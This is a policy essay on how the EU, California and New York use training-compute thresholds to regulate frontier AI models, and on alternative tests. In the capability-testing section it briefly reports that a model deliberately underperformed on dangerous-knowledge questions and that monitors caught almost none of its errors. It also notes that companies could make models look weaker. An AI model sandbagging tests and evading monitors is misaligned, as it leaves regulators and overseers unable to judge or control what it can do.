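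Since August 2026, fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A provider can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence and follow the extra rules while the Commission decides. Good safeguards are not grounds for an exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

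California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold ten times as high. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Developers who meet only the compute test must publish a high-level transparency report, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025).

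New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of California's definitions. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies that only use or build on someone else's model aren't frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A federal bill, *The Frontier Act* (2026), published by Rep. Trahan's office, uses the same definition based on 10^26 operations.

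| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Operations that count | Floating-point | Integer or floating-point | Integer or floating-point |
| In force | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Extra test for the heaviest duties | None | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Can officials add a model below the line? | Yes | No | No |
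| Who can change the number | European Commission | Legislature | Legislature |

Only the EU can change its threshold without passing a new law. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, though experts and EU governments had urged one. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025).

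California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes for the legislature to make. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law and, from 2028, recommend amendments each year.

### Six operations per parameter per token

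The usual estimate of training compute starts with the matrix multiplications in a transformer. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this step costs two operations per parameter. During training, the software then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes six operations. With P for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, the total is:

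C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here is the result for three models trained on 15 trillion tokens each:

| Model | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 100 billion parameters | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Mixture-of-experts, 30 billion active parameters | 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 1.5 × 10^13 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| The dense model, looped four times | 4 × 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |

The dense model is just below the EU's threshold. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a provider that reported 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith could have used 1.17 × 10^25 and exceeded the threshold.

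The formula gives the wrong total for the other two models if it is applied carelessly. If the mixture-of-experts model has 300 billion parameters in total, using that figure for P gives 2.7 × 10^25, which is ten times too high. The looped model has no more parameters than the dense one, so the formula gives 9 × 10^24 and misses the extra loops. The looped model's actual total would exceed the EU threshold even if its developer saved computation by sending the adjustments back through only the last loop. Training would then take 12 operations per parameter per token instead of 24, or 1.8 × 10^25 in all.

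The Commission recommends the formula only for "some dense" transformers. Its more general method multiplies the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass, which gives the right answer for all three models.

The formula also leaves out the work that attention does to compare tokens, which grows with the length of the text. According to a footnote in the guidelines, this work is negligible if the model has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. Practically every language model meets this condition. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites instead compares the context with the width of the model's vectors. By that paper's formula, a model with vectors of 8,192 numbers needs about 8% more compute than the estimate if it trains on texts of 8,192 tokens, and twice the estimate if the texts are about 98,000 tokens long.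 A purely recurrent model doesn't do this work, so on long texts it could have as many parameters as a transformer but a much lower count of training operations.

Providers can also estimate training operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time in use, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. With the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100, 10,000 chips at 50% utilisation would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days and 10^26 in about eight months. This method works without knowledge of the architecture, and a looped model's extra loops would be counted as extra chip-hours. But it depends on honest records, and Ansari points out that the EU and the United States have relied on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

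### What belongs in the total

In the EU, a provider has to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples it discarded. It can leave out the compute used for evaluations, failed experiments and training a larger model that it distils into a smaller one.

The rule on distillation can make a large difference to the count. Suppose a company trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^25 operations. It then uses this model to generate 10 trillion tokens and trains a model a tenth of the size on them. Generating the text takes two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^24 in total, and training the small model adds 1.2 × 10^24. The small model's total is therefore 5.2 × 10^24, about half the EU threshold, although much of what it learned came from a model well above that threshold.

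It is unclear when to stop counting training operations for a model that keeps learning. In its guidelines, the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run begins as part of the same model, and asks providers to monitor the total throughout the model's life. If the dense model in the table learned from 5 billion tokens a day after release, it would cross the EU threshold in about 11 months without another large training run. But the Act's preamble refers to compute that improves a model "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that later learning doesn't count. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

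The Commission would treat customers who did the training themselves as providers only if they used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A thousand copies could therefore diverge without anyone taking on new duties.

### Operations on spiking and analog chips

The European Commission defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", which a computer stores as an integer multiplied by a power of a fixed base, as in 15 × 10^2 for 1,500. The definition fits even GPUs imperfectly. An "assignment" could include copying a number, but the factor of six doesn't count copying. The definition doesn't cover integer arithmetic, so a developer who managed to train a model entirely in integers could claim to have used no floating-point operations. The annex on counting treats every floating-point precision equally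 but doesn't mention integers.

California and New York avoid that gap by including integer operations. The difference would matter on a neuromorphic chip. Suppose a neuron connects to 1,000 others, and the chip stores their charges as integers. When the neuron spikes, the chip adds a weight to each of the 1,000 charges. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike is either present or absent. These additions count as 1,000 operations under the two state laws and as none under a literal reading of the European one.

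When a neuron stays silent, the chip skips the additions. Counting them anyway would more than triple the total for a network like SpikingBrain-7B, whose neurons are silent in about 69% of time steps. The Commission refers to operations "performed", which suggests leaving skipped ones out. The total would then depend on how often the neurons fired. A developer could only guess that before training, but EU providers are supposed to estimate their compute before the main run starts.

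A voltage on an analog chip isn't an integer with an exponent, so someone who read the EU definition literally would count only operations in the chip's digital parts. An official could instead count equivalent operations, as an on-chip meter might, by multiplying each array's size by the number of times the chip used it. Engineers could agree on the count because they know what each array should compute.

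Thresholds that count training operations would be harder to apply to the block of glass that Wright and colleagues propose, in which light passes through a continuous material. An engineer could simulate the glass by dividing it into small cells, but halving the width of the cells would give eight times as many of them and a much higher operation count, and the physics doesn't determine the right size. A device that learned without working backwards through its layers also wouldn't fit the factor of six used to estimate training operations.

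These problems remain hypothetical as long as developers train on GPUs. Moving a trained model to another chip doesn't reset its count, because the Commission includes the compute used to train any weights that a developer reuses. For example, SpikingBrain-7B's developers trained it on about 150 billion tokens, but they started from Qwen2.5-7B, which had already been trained on about 18 trillion. Their own training used less than 1% of the total tokens. The American definitions also count both the original training run and later modifications.

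### The same capability for less compute

Even a perfect count of training operations is useful only if it indicates what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations, a trend called algorithmic progress. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

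At the low end of that range, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years. At the high end, the same drop would happen in less than seven months. A legislature that reviewed its threshold every year might keep up with the slow rate but could not keep up with the fast one.

Limiting compute wouldn't necessarily stop this progress. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used in the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Nine needed almost no compute, often because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics.

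Developing the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, including all the experiments in the original paper, on one machine with eight GPUs. That is 250,000 times less than the EU threshold. These estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests on bigger models, so the true totals are higher, but the transformer's would still be far below the threshold if it were a hundred times larger. Regulators who watch for large training runs will probably notice the next architecture only when it is used at scale, not when it is invented.

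Even at the slow rate, a year of progress could let a new model match a leading one and fall outside California's law. If a model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, its developer could match it a year later with about 6.7 × 10^25, which is below the law's threshold.

The newer model wouldn't be a "frontier model" under SB 53. Its developer would still be a frontier developer because of the older model, but the duty to publish a transparency report applies only to frontier models. The newer model would still be well above the EU's lower threshold.

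In Europe, the more immediate complaint is that the threshold covers too many models. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably cross it within months, although the law is meant for the most advanced ones. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that a fixed threshold would miss efficient new models while still covering older, less capable ones that used more compute.

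Architecture affects how well a count of training operations tracks capability. If the mixture-of-experts model in the earlier table performed as well as the dense one, it would have reached the same capability with 30% of the operations. Training with extra loops is less of a problem for the threshold, because it raises the count along with the model's skill at multi-step problems. But a developer can also add loops after training, as researchers did with Ouro, or let a model think for longer before it answers, and neither adds any training operations.

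### Is a rough filter good enough?

A compute threshold can be an easy way to decide which models deserve closer attention, even if it doesn't measure danger accurately. Developers know roughly how much compute they plan to use, so a regulator can act before the model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) defends thresholds on these grounds and adds that tests for dangerous abilities can't detect kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which informed SB 53, calls thresholds "imperfect but necessary tools". It recommends that policymakers be ready to replace the metric as well as update the number.

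Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, distillation and extra computation when a model is used can all improve it without adding much to its training total. Scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting when a particular ability will appear, so nobody could show that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

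Hooker also gives examples of small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which beats Falcon 180B. These examples are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than the parameter counts suggest. Falcon had more than 22 times as many parameters, but Llama trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Falcon used only about five times as much compute. Rating the weaker model five times higher is still a serious error for a threshold, but a law that counted parameters would have rated it more than 22 times higher.

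The EU's law partly addresses Hooker's criticism. A provider can contest the presumption if its model used a lot of compute to little effect, and the Commission can designate an efficient model below the threshold. California and New York have no such power, so efficient models are a bigger problem for them. A developer wrongly included under SB 53 has to publish a report, while one wrongly included under the EU's law has to follow all of its rules on systemic risk.

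The filter argument is weaker when training above the threshold is illegal. Barnett considers such an agreement, under which governments would have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved. They would then need to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, until the approach became unworkable. The agreement would probably have to restrict some AI research too.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using broad capability tests to recalibrate the threshold. If a new model matched the previous best with half the compute, officials could halve the threshold. Hooker also favours a threshold that changes as the field advances, for example one that covers a top percentage of new models. Either approach would help while most developers use similar methods. But if a new architecture matched a frontier transformer with a hundredth of the compute, officials would have to lower California's threshold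 from 10^26 to 10^24 to cover it. The lower threshold would also cover an ordinary transformer with 14 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. To avoid that, officials would need a separate threshold for each architecture, and someone would have to decide which one applied to a hybrid.

### Testing capabilities directly

California's law contains sensible criteria for replacing the threshold. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

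Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators want to know, and they need only inputs and outputs. The Commission can already add benchmarks to its criteria. But testing comes after training, when the company has already spent the money and someone could steal the model. The result can also depend on the settings, as DiffusionGemma's two ways of writing show, or on whether the model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI's monitors caught almost none of the deliberate errors that GPT-6 Astra made on questions about dangerous knowledge. A company that wants to avoid regulation also has little reason to look hard for its model's best performance.

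Regulators also need a way to choose which models to test. Thousands of small models appear every year, and fully testing each one would waste a lot of effort. Regulators could still use a compute threshold for the first sorting, with a few inexpensive tests for models somewhat below it.

### Company size and spending

Revenue and spending don't depend on a model's architecture or chips, and auditors already check company accounts. SB 53's revenue test would apply in the same way whether a company trained on GPUs, spiking chips or glass, but at present it applies only to developers who have met the compute test.

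PolicyRisk's *HR9925* describes a federal bill that would add a spending test. A developer would count as "large" only if it had a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, had spent $1 billion or more on AI development in the previous three years, and had earned over $50 million. Total spending has an advantage over the compute for one training run because it can include the cost of staff, failed experiments and the larger model from which a smaller one was distilled.

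A threshold set in money also becomes outdated, since cheaper chips and better algorithms let a company do more with the same budget. It is also a poor guide to the danger of any particular model. Large companies make plenty of harmless models, and a small company with a very efficient method might build a dangerous one without reaching $1 billion. In the findings of SB 53, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislature accepted that smaller companies might one day create catastrophic risks and that this could require another law.

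### A model's loss on text

Regulators could also measure how well a model predicts text, usually by its loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. A lower loss means better predictions, however many operations the training took. Scaling laws let developers forecast the loss before a large run, so this measure could suit California's preference for early decisions better than most capability tests.

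The comparison needs care because models divide text into tokens of different lengths. Regulators would have to convert the loss into bits per byte of text:

bits per byte = loss per token / (bytes per token × ln 2)

A model with a loss of 1.8 and tokens averaging 4.5 bytes scores 0.58. A second model with a loss of 2.0 and tokens averaging 5.2 bytes scores 0.55, so it predicts the text better even though its loss per token is higher.

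The test text would have to be new and secret, or a model might have memorised it. Companies could make a model look worse than it is, for instance by spreading its probabilities more evenly without changing which token it ranks first. Evaluators with access to the token scores could reverse this method. Reinforcement learning is a harder problem because it often makes a model better at tasks and worse at predicting ordinary text. Regulators would therefore want to measure the base model, before that training, and would miss whatever the training added.

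A threshold based on loss also works only if the model assigns probabilities to text. Transformer, mixture-of-experts, looped and recurrent language models all do, so loss is more robust than an operation count to most changes of architecture so far. For a masked diffusion model, testers can usually calculate only a lower bound on the probability of a text, which gives an upper bound on loss. The model would therefore seem less capable than it is and might escape regulation it should face.

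A regulator could estimate a system's loss on text even without getting probabilities from it. In 1951 Claude Shannon measured how predictable English is by having people guess the next letter of a passage until they got it right. From the number of guesses, he estimated that each letter carried between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information for a reader who knew the preceding text. A regulator could run the same test on a diffusion model, an analog chip or a system whose workings were secret. But the test would give a range instead of an exact loss, and a system trained mainly on video or on controlling robots might guess letters badly however capable it was at other things.
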